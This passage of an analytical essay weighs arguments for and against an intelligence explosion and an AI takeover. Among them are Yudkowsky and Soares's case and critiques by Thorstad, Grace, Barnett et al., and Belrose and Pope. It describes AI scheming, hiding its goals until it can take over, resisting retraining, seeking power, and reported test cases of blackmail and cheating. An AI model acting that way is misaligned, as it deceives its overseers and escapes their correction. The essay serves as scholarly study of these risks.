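Critics object that the copies would also share the original's blind spots, so the thousandth would add much less than the second. This objection applies to the current case, which relies on millions of automated researchers, but not to I. J. Good's, which relies on a single brilliant machine. The exponent λ in the formula above accounts for some of this loss. Thorstad's evidence about chess and weather prediction can't be used to estimate how large the loss would be, because it measures how well a system does one task, not how much research many systems can do.

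His objection still has some force against the most dramatic forecasts. If raising the quality of each automated researcher takes exponentially more computing power, automation might produce an enormous amount of research at roughly the level of today's best scientists, but no intelligence as far beyond ours as ours is beyond that of mice. The commenter on *Summary* accepts this, but thinks that AI doing orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people would matter about as much in practice as such an intelligence.

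### What is wrong with Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Thorstad argues that the two leading philosophical defenses don't overcome his reasons for doubt. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the difference between Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point, and one that favors the thesis, because Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still to be made.

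Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design machines. He says some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Chalmers could avoid this problem by talking about design ability throughout, but Thorstad points out that the Turing example would then fit badly. It isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, and Turing's achievements are themselves a reason to think that he was much better at design than an average person.

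Both criticisms of the example seem right to me as a matter of logic, so to speak, but they leave the conclusion untouched.

The newer calculations, such as the one by Chan and colleagues, use years of data on AI research instead of one famous scientist. But those data also cover only one part of the curve, so they can't show that returns will hold up when AI is a thousand times better than today's.

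Bostrom gave more detail, and Thorstad sorts it into three groups. The first contains plausible stories that Bostrom reads too much into, such as engineers quickly improving the first computer emulation of a human brain or an AI absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad expects improvements like these but sees no reason why they should add up to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, he notes, and it has taken us only so far. (No single person has read it all, however, so an AI that had might still do better than any of us.)

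In the second group of arguments, Bostrom suggests that one software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap, or that an AI might improve rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough for it to work on itself. Both are possible, but Thorstad finds no evidence for either in Bostrom's book, and without evidence the arguments come close to assuming their conclusion.

The third is a misread trend. Bostrom's hyperbolic model requires recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To support this, he supposed that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and software advances. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence didn't double along with the hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

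The first half of that answer is a weaker objection than it appears, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, not for one more doubling. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it grew about 3 million-fold while research effort grew only eighteen-fold. The effort needed for each extra unit of capacity therefore fell more than 100,000-fold, a steep decline of the kind that Bostrom's model assumes. Thorstad's conclusion depends on the second half, the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware, which again depends on the choice of scale.

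Thorstad is nevertheless right that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't provide enough evidence for an explosion. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he says he began the paper around 2021 and chose these arguments because excellent philosophers had made them. He acknowledges that others have since built models that favor rapid growth. Those models need a response separate from his criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom.

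### An event without a test

The essayist Freddie deBoer argues in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event* that nobody has defined the singularity precisely or specified a test for whether one is happening or has happened, so no prediction about it can turn out to be wrong. He adds that the vagueness suits journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price.

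Some researchers share this worry. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that scholars disagree about whether the singularity is an event or a period and whether one has already happened, and says this disagreement casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. The company heads' remarks in 2026 have done little to resolve that doubt.

But several authors have offered definitions. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The strong definition avoids arguments about where to set the threshold, since a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold, but it describes something physically impossible.

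deBoer also says that no equations prove that runaway AI will inevitably happen. That is true, but there are equations that state what it would take. Ord proves that when AI improves in successive generations, a mathematical singularity requires two things. The times between generations must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to infinity. Huge gains aren't enough if the generations don't get shorter quickly enough. Small and shrinking gains of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on are enough if they do.

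The useful test for a real process is whether progress keeps speeding up as AI improves. If AI were doing nearly all AI research and each doubling of software efficiency still took longer than the one before, that would be strong evidence against a software explosion. Doublings that kept getting shorter would be evidence for one. Forecasters would have to agree on the measure in advance, and no finite record could prove that the acceleration will continue. Still, the prediction could fail, which deBoer says is impossible.

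His charge therefore holds against people who say we are "in the singularity" without explaining what they mean, but it has little force against a forecast with a stated measure and date. Even where it holds, it shows only that a claim is too vague to assess, which is no reason to expect slow progress.

### Retreating to a weaker claim

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the singularity hypothesis by separating a strong version from a weak one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces less serious objections, and is nearly as worrisome for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the philosophers' criticism, makes a similar concession. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety.

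In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad says that people use the word "weak" to "backpedal out of what people said". He describes the weak version as the claim that AI will improve, but not necessarily at an accelerating rate or to a level far beyond the best humans. He calls that an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion, and complains that its defenders cite nobody for the definition.

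He is right about Good, Chalmers and Bostrom, who all predicted much more than that. But Vinge's 1993 forecast was about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, so the more modest usage isn't new. If the objections to the strong version are good, it is sensible to move to a weaker one, but defenders who do so can't keep conclusions that only the strong version supports.

One such conclusion is that a single AI could quickly come to dominate the world. Thorstad points out that slower progress would give rival projects more time to compete and everyone else more time to react. A less powerful AI would also find it harder to cause a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain in more detail how it would happen. These are good reasons to doubt that the weak version is as dangerous as the strong one, but they give less reason for calm, because growth well short of hyperbolic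 can still leave people little time. At a constant ten times today's pace, for example, AI would make ten years' worth of progress every year.

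## The case that advanced AI would have alien values and take control

Vinge did not explain why a machine would want to escape our control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, try to explain this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will have alien values, meaning goals that bear no close relation to ours or to what its developers trained it for. They expect it to kill everyone, mostly as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

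Their argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It requires only that AI become powerful enough to defeat humanity, whether that takes a week or thirty years. *The Problem*, an essay on the same theme, gives one reason to think that AI won't stop at human level. The birth canal limited the size of human brains, and a wider canal would have made walking harder. But developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

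### What training rewards

A language model contains billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, which together determine what it writes in reply to any text. Training starts from random numbers, so the first replies are gibberish. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then measures the error in each reply, works out which way to shift every number to make the error a little smaller, and shifts them all. The basic rule for each number is

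new value = old value − step size × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that number rises. If the slope is 3 and the step size is 0.01, the number falls by 0.03. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, people or other programs score the model's answers, and the procedure shifts the numbers toward whatever earns a higher score.

Under this rule, the score depends only on what the model does, not on its motives, so any inner workings that lead to high-scoring behavior will do. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers understand the code that adjusts the numbers but know very little about how the resulting AI works inside. Soares tells the interviewer Yascha Mounk in *Nate Soares* that programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to some piece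 of code and fix it. They can't do that with a modern AI, which is why he says companies grow AI instead of building it.

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book argues that trained AIs come to act as if they want things. A chess program feels nothing about its queen, but it will defend the queen against every attack you try, and only that behavior matters to you as its opponent. If a company trains an AI on projects that take weeks, the high scores go to systems that find another way when their first plan fails.

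*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, argues that the book needs a further premise here that it hardly defends, which is that nobody could build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals. This may matter less in practice than it seems because, as the review also points out, companies are trying to build AI employees that act on their own.

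### Three gaps

Yudkowsky and Soares chiefly argue that developers have no reliable way to give an AI the goals they intend. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a critical essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares name three places where the attempt goes wrong.

The first gap is between what developers intend and what they train the AI to do. A company may want a chatbot that is good for people, but it can't easily measure that, so it rewards something it can measure. In the book, a fictional company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users so that they keep paying for it, and people can be delighted by something that harms them. But according to *IABIED Book Review*, a long summary of the book and its critics, Yudkowsky and Soares' main worry is that even a company with exactly the right target couldn't get an AI to adopt it.

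That is because of a second gap, between what the AI does in training and the motives it develops. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in the supplement that if you train a robot to paint your barn red, it might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colors, or approving looks from you, and most likely a mixture of many such things. Any of these motives could lead it to paint the barn, so you can't tell from the red barn which ones it has.

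Something similar happened in 2022 in a simple video game called CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. *IABIED Book Review* notes that the book seems to leave this experiment out, even though it is better evidence than a made-up example about a barn. The experiment shows that a real system can learn the wrong goal while its behavior in training looks perfect. However, the system was very simple, and placing the coin at random during training helps to fix the problem.

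The third gap is between the AI's motives and how it satisfies them once it has more power. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells the book's stories about what Mink might do as a superintelligence. In the simplest one, Mink wants only the delighted users the company trained it to produce, and it gets them by caging people and making them chat around the clock. With a slightly different motive, it prefers artificial chat partners and kills all the real ones. With a still stranger motive, it has its artificial partners send it strings of nonsense, which satisfy it more than any real conversation could.

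Yudkowsky and Soares call the cage story a toy example and expect the truth to be more complicated. I give it more weight than they do because the training in it worked. Mink wants what its makers rewarded. While it was weak, it could get delighted users only by pleasing them, and the disaster comes entirely from the options it gained later.

### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that such gaps can be wide is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors by a single standard, how many copies of their genes they passed on. Those who liked sweet food ate more ripe fruit, got more energy and left more children. Our ancestors therefore evolved a taste for sugar, which they satisfied without thinking about offspring. Once people were clever enough, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but has no calories, and contraception, which lets them have sex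 without having children. Hardly anyone has adopted passing on their genes as a goal, even though biologists have explained that this is what natural selection favors.

In an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that did care only about their genes. They would never have sex with birth control, and they would give up candy as soon as it harmed their chances of reproducing. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they used more of the family's resources than they contributed.

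The book's supplement also describes an informal poll in which people considered whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to each be born with one of their chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent refused. A child normally gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the offer is genetically equivalent to having about 43,000 children. Yudkowsky and Soares divide by 46 instead and get 21,739, which is too low. They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers are not a representative sample and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

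The analogy with evolution proves that a process that selects only for results can produce a mind that understands the target but doesn't care about it, because one real case is enough to show that this can happen. It also suggests that the outcome is hard to predict, since someone who knew only that genes were the target would hardly have predicted ice cream, let alone sucralose. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and Barnett and colleagues object that gradient descent shapes a network much more directly than evolution shapes a brain.

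Yudkowsky and Soares also use the analogy to explain why today's chatbots are mostly helpful. Early humans reproduced successfully in the conditions they evolved in, and the difference between their motives and what evolution had selected for became obvious only when technology gave them new options. If that is right, both sides should expect AI to be helpful in familiar conditions, so seeing such behavior can't do much to settle the dispute.

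### Why a smarter AI would keep its goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence does not make an agent see that a silly goal is silly and drop it, contrary to what many people expect of a superintelligence. Bostrom proposed the thesis in 2012, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* quotes his definition: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. You can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence, just as you can't work out how far east a town is from how far north it is.

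In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of making tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell such cubes to feed a family would work out how to make many of them, even if they found the cubes boring. An AI could have the same planning ability connected directly to its actions, so that it always did whatever produced the most cubes. It might also get full marks in an ethics exam, but its answers about right and wrong would have no influence on its choices.

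The orthogonality thesis is only about which AIs are possible. According to Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, these include nice AIs as well as AIs that make paperclips. The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people infer from this modest claim that alignment is extremely unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares do not make that inference here. They write that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with a particular goal. The thesis counters the hope that intelligence alone will make AI good, but they need a separate argument about what training is likely to produce.

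### Counting goals

Part of that argument relies on counting the goals that would produce equally good behavior in training. When the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, an AI gets the same score whether it aims for the coin, the end of the level, anything yellow or anything round. A random choice among those four goals would pick the intended one a quarter of the time. More generally, if N goals lead to equally good behavior in training and g of them are acceptable to people, a random choice has probability g/N of picking an acceptable one.

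Yudkowsky and Soares think that N is enormous. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that acting friendly doesn't make an AI friendly, because many different goals could lead it to act that way, and most of those goals would end badly if a powerful AI pursued them hard.

They also think g is tiny, because caring about people a little, or in slightly the wrong way, isn't enough. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* gives several examples. A superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might make us repeat the same "best" day forever. One that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. Another might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Even an AI that wanted to preserve us might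 want to change us first, much as people who love nature would like to get rid of mosquitoes that kill children.

This explains how they can be so confident about the outcome while admitting that they have no idea what the AI would want. *IABIED Book Review* compares it to a lottery, in which you can't predict the winning number but can safely predict that you won't win. The comparison assumes that all outcomes are equally likely, but critics reply that training strongly favors some solutions over others. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject that assumption, because they believe gradient descent favors preferences that are "complex, weird, and unintended". The dispute is therefore mostly about which goals training favors, and counting the possible goals can't settle it.

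### From strange goals to taking control

Proponents expect an AI with a strange goal to be dangerous because agents with very different goals need many of the same things, an idea Bostrom named "instrumental convergence" in 2012. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that even a robot designed only to play chess would try to acquire more resources and would resist being turned off, because it could no longer play chess. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* argues that control of the whole world would help with almost any aim.

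An AI with the wrong goal would also have a reason to avoid retraining. Most people would refuse a pill that made them care only about spreading their genes, since they would then do less for the people and things they love now. For the same reason, an AI that understood its situation might behave well until its developers could no longer change it. Cold Takes compares this to plotters hiding their intentions before a coup, and predicts that any warning signs would be easy to misread.

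Whether the AI would win depends on how far ahead of us it is. In *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, Benjamin Todd asks readers to picture 100 chimps trying to control 10,000 humans. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a modern military against an army from the 1800s. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, forcing humanity to turn to the AI for cures. They use the story to argue that people can't list, let alone block, the plans of something much cleverer than they are, not to predict this particular plot. The reviewer for The Argument is unconvinced by other parts of their book but accepts this point, having watched young children try to outwit adults without knowing which clues give them away.

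The AI could kill people without hating them. It might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere, produce more waste heat than people can survive, or kill us to make sure we never build a rival AI. People would survive only if the AI specifically wanted them to, so the argument again depends on the claim that such values are a narrow target.

### Only one try

Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting early versions fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once AI is able to kill everyone and resist correction, because a serious mistake would then leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can test their methods only on weaker AI, but the methods have to work on the stronger AI the first time.

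*A Closer Look at Before and After* gives a thought experiment in which you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. To test him, you first make him the pretend dictator of your town. He behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so you learn little about what he would do with a real army.

Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI foolish enough to fall for this is a different AI from one that can recognize a real chance. If developers instead learned to read the AI's "mind" and predict what it would do, they would be relying on a theory of how minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody could test that theory under the conditions that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that having several superintelligences police one another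 wouldn't help, because that arrangement too would have to work the first time.

Their example of a well-tested theory that fails in new conditions is Newton's physics. It predicts motion at everyday speeds very well, but anyone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss. The early signs that the theory was wrong were small, such as a slight oddity in Mercury's orbit. The book also compares AI to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but often can't repair after launch.

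A common reply is that AI will improve gradually and fail in smaller ways first. In the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant answers that gradual progress "does not change the need to generalize" from failures people survive to failures they don't. Another points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so a change of conditions isn't always a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a problem here because the AI's incentives change, since a takeover attempt makes little sense until it is likely to succeed. But a defender of their argument in that discussion concedes that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs later. If such an attempt failed, it would warn people of the danger.

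## The case that the path from training to takeover has missing steps

Most critics of Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the starting point of their argument, that developers adjust billions of numbers without understanding what comes out. But the critics deny that this leads, step by step, to an AI that wants to take over the world and can do it.

In "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", Barnett and colleagues dispute nearly every step from training to takeover. All three are co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they open by saying that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. They would lose a lot of business if governments stopped developers from building advanced AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. That is a good reason to check their facts, but they mostly offer arguments, which readers can judge for themselves.

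### How strongly AI pursues its goals

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists gaps in the case for existential risk, though she allows that someone may be able to fill them. One gap is that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A utility maximizer gives every possible outcome a score and always takes the action with the highest expected score. Such a machine would try to control almost everything, because almost anything might raise its score a little.

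No physical system can do that calculation in full, so Grace places real systems on a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end and, near the other, a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. She thinks a lot of useful AI could stay near the thermostat's end. For example, a robot might tidy a house by following a huge number of rules like "if in the hallway, move north". It would never look for new ways to get the house tidy, and it would have no tendency to become more single-minded.

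Customers might also prefer milder systems to strong maximizers. If strong maximizers do damage whenever someone states their objective slightly wrong, building them is less profitable. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Events have weakened this objection. Grace wrote before ChatGPT came out, and she described one future in which people mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, like an image generator. Companies have since chosen to build agents that work on long projects by themselves. An AI also doesn't have to be a perfect maximizer to be dangerous. Grace says people may not be far along her spectrum but are already close enough to maximizers to be alarming.

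Grace's point about short-term goals is stronger. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. Taking over the world makes sense only for an agent that cares a lot about the distant future, and she sees limited commercial demand for AI with century-long plans. Training on projects that last weeks might still produce long-term goals, but nobody has explained why it would.

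### Evolution or upbringing

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on evolution to show how far a mind's motives can drift from what shaped it. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what the brain learns during life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains the network, and they don't find it surprising that the extra stage made the results hard to predict.

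They think raising a child is a closer analogy, and write that "you do get what you train for." If a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, you can predict quite reliably that the child will too.

The criticism of the evolution analogy is good, and the analogy is a poor guide to how large the drift will be. But direct control of the parameters doesn't guarantee the right motives. Gradient descent adjusts parameters directly, and it produced an AI that learned to run to the end of the CoinRun level rather than get the coin. Upbringing also relies on feelings a child already has, such as shame and a wish for approval, and nobody knows whether a language model has anything that serves the same function. Even with children, upbringing works imperfectly. Medieval Christians grew up with a rule against lending at interest, and some of their bankers disguised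 the interest as exchange fees.

### Strange values and familiar ones

The online supplement to the book lists cases in which AI behaved badly, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test, cheating on programming tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and antisemitic outbursts by xAI's Grok. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every behavior on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok borrowed the name of Hitler, a real person. They add that such behavior is rare. They also argue that since Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor making people more intelligent, the two should also accept superintelligent AI that is morally similar to people.

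A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay calls the dispute about alien values a red herring. The commenter argues that a superintelligent human would also pose a high risk of disaster, because that person would have preferences the rest of us don't share, and probably selfish ones. This seems right. Many dictators have done terrible things with familiar motives, and without the ability to copy themselves as an AI could. But human tyrants usually want subjects, so human-like selfishness makes loss of control a more natural forecast than the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

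Grace doubts that small differences between an AI's values and human values would be fatal. She argues that human values span a range, since people would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting them decide the long-run future would be no worse, on average, than letting another person's values decide it.

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile because leaving out one part, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the result. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Image generators don't leave out noses. That's a mistake a child makes when drawing from memory, and leaving out boredom is a mistake a person makes when writing down human values from memory. A system that learns from a huge number of examples makes much smaller errors. (She did once see a generated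 face made of neon green goo.)

The comparison is weak, however, because an image generator produces typical faces, while a powerful planner searches for whatever outcome ranks highest by its values, and that outcome may resemble nothing in its training. Grace also makes one large exception for an AI that understood its situation, since it could pretend to have the values its trainers wanted, and its real values could then be almost anything.

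Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests an old example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence asked to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, and asked whether it would do this. It refused, explaining that the aim was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. So the old picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally poorly describes language models. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know what we mean and not care, and a good answer in a chat doesn't show whether the model would care.

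### Counting possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that many different goals would produce good behavior in training, and that few of those goals are safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has made a similar argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims until it can pursue its own. In his argument, schemers can have almost any goal, so there are "more" of them than of honest AIs, and we should expect training to produce one, other things being equal.

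AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, shows that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million addition problems that pair two numbers of up to four digits. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of them. The number of ways to answer all 100 million while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give nonsense for the other problems. Yet networks trained this way learn to solve problems that weren't in their training data.

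Other researchers deliberately trained bad networks, which were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and ended at a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right. Training evidently doesn't pick at random among the networks that fit the data, so we can't infer how likely we are to get a bad one from how many there are. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, states the assumption this inference needs, which is that we should expect the more numerous kind "absent any strong reason" to expect the other.

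In the discussion under the essay, defenders of the argument reply that we should weight each goal by its simplicity, because training favors simple solutions. That explains why networks learn addition, but the simplest goal that fits the training needn't be one we would like. "Be helpful to people" may be more complex than many goals that are bad for us.

One commenter adds a more important difference. Testing can reveal that a network has learned the wrong rule for addition, because the network will give wrong answers. But a schemer will give the right answers whatever its final goal is, so testing it on new examples can't distinguish good goals from bad ones.

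This reply defends the counting argument only for AI that already schemes. The same commenter agrees that counting is negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, so the reply can't be used to show that training will produce a schemer. The order in which an AI learns things also matters. If it acquires decent goals before it is clever enough to deceive its trainers, it has no reason to exchange them for worse ones later, and any deception would protect those goals.

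Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is far more confident than their criticism justifies. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't show that scheming won't happen, and they only sketch their evidence that it is unlikely. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

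### What the power-seeking theorems prove

An AI with strange goals is much more dangerous if most goals give it a reason to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something like this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and end up in any of three other states. If each of the four states is equally likely to be its favorite, switching off is best only a quarter of the time. With 99 other states, that falls to 1 in 100.

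Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In symbols, the power of a state s is

(1 − γ)/γ × average of (V − R)

where R is the reward for being in s now, V is the most reward the agent could collect from s onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much it values later rewards. The average covers all the rewards it might turn out to want. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another, apart from their labels, then at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards make it the more powerful of the two as make it the less powerful. Shutdown offers hardly any options, so an agent that chooses optimally will tend to avoid it.

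Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions its relevance to catastrophe. Power would help many agents reach their goals, but it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The forecast is right only if AIs care about nothing else enough to hold them back.

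He also shows that counting states can give silly results. Suppose developers replace the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of states where the AI can do only harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world in the model, so by the theorem most AIs should go there, and the danger would be easy to avoid. If we reply that a clever AI would see that all these states are worth about the same to it, we can no longer conclude that AIs will resist shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

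Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about an agent's actual values by reshuffling them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't, and adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him more likely to choose a crime. He thinks that AI with a decent capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training would be similar. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this, so the objection shows that the theorem can't settle the dispute, but it doesn't settle the dispute either.

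In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow concedes more to the forecasters. He supposes that a superintelligence, Sia, has randomly drawn desires, and asks what we could still predict about her. He finds that she is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and lead to more choices later. If she can either take a prize today and end the game or wait and choose from four later prizes, there is a four-in-five chance that she will wait, because her favorite is probably among the later ones.

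But these biases don't amount to a desire for survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. A bias toward more choices favors roulette. Killing all the humans might leave more to chance, since nobody knows how they would fight back, and a world without people might present her with fewer decisions. An outcome can also be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. When a critic raised another example, Gallow answered that two of the biases favored opposite choices and that he had "no idea" which was stronger.

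Even the desire to keep one's goals, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can be perfectly rational in choosing the means to its goals and still let those goals change.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney proves that, on some definitions of power, agents with random goals tend to choose more of it. But which of two positions is more powerful often depends on the agent. An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to prevent a few terrible outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants to bring about a few excellent ones. Tarsney thinks the result may predict little in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing power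 is risky.

It predicts more when an AI has a good chance of near-absolute power, because then it could have almost any outcome it liked. Suppose an AI rates its future under human control at 0.6, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. It does better by attempting a takeover once its chance of success passes 60 percent. If it rated its future under human control at 0.99, it would need a chance above 99 percent. Greater ability therefore makes an attempt more attractive to an AI that has a lot to gain. But the calculation leaves out any aversion to seizing power, which Tarsney acknowledges an AI might have. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that countries seek power but don't destroy every rival, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

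Tarsney says that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry. He's right, but the theorems don't supply such a number, because developers don't draw an AI's goals at random. They will try to train power-seeking out of it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this training could backfire. Power often helps an AI get results that earn rewards, so punishing the attempts people notice may teach it to seek power discreetly.

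### Whether danger arrives suddenly

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will have only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues object that there is a lot of room between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, couldn't easily be shut down, but it couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AI to pass through this middle range, giving people time to notice problems and correct them. They say language models became so much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through this kind of correction.

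In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier also argues that the book needs a sudden jump in capability but barely defends one, giving the idea of a rapid takeoff two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has been in that range for years. Collier also finds it suspicious that the conclusion never changes, and she calls the thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book says AI will have alien values because companies grow it instead of designing it, but Yudkowsky already predicted alien values in 2006, when he expected people to design it.

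Yudkowsky replied that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff. His colleague Max Harms wrote a longer response, *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In the discussion of it, Collier conceded that her wording about a runaway explosion had been too extreme, but still held that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

Part of this disagreement is about what "sudden" means. Yudkowsky is right that slow progress could also end in disaster. But his argument requires a point at which the lessons from weaker AI stop applying, and the speed of progress doesn't establish one. He and Soares argue that this point comes when an AI could take over, because its incentives then change. That change matters mainly if the AI has been hiding its intentions until then, so the claim that we get only one try also depends on scheming. If AI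 does scheme, the long middle period that Barnett and colleagues describe is less reassuring, because people can correct only the faults they see. Microsoft's employees can reveal its faults to the press, but a scheming AI may have no one in that position.

### A theory that fits every observation

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because companies trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that you could raise a similar doubt about anyone's motives. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or planning to poison everybody, but they think you should assume generosity unless you have specific evidence of a plot. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers would get language models to behave well, then decided that this had been compatible with their theory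 all along. If the theory makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can test it until it's too late.

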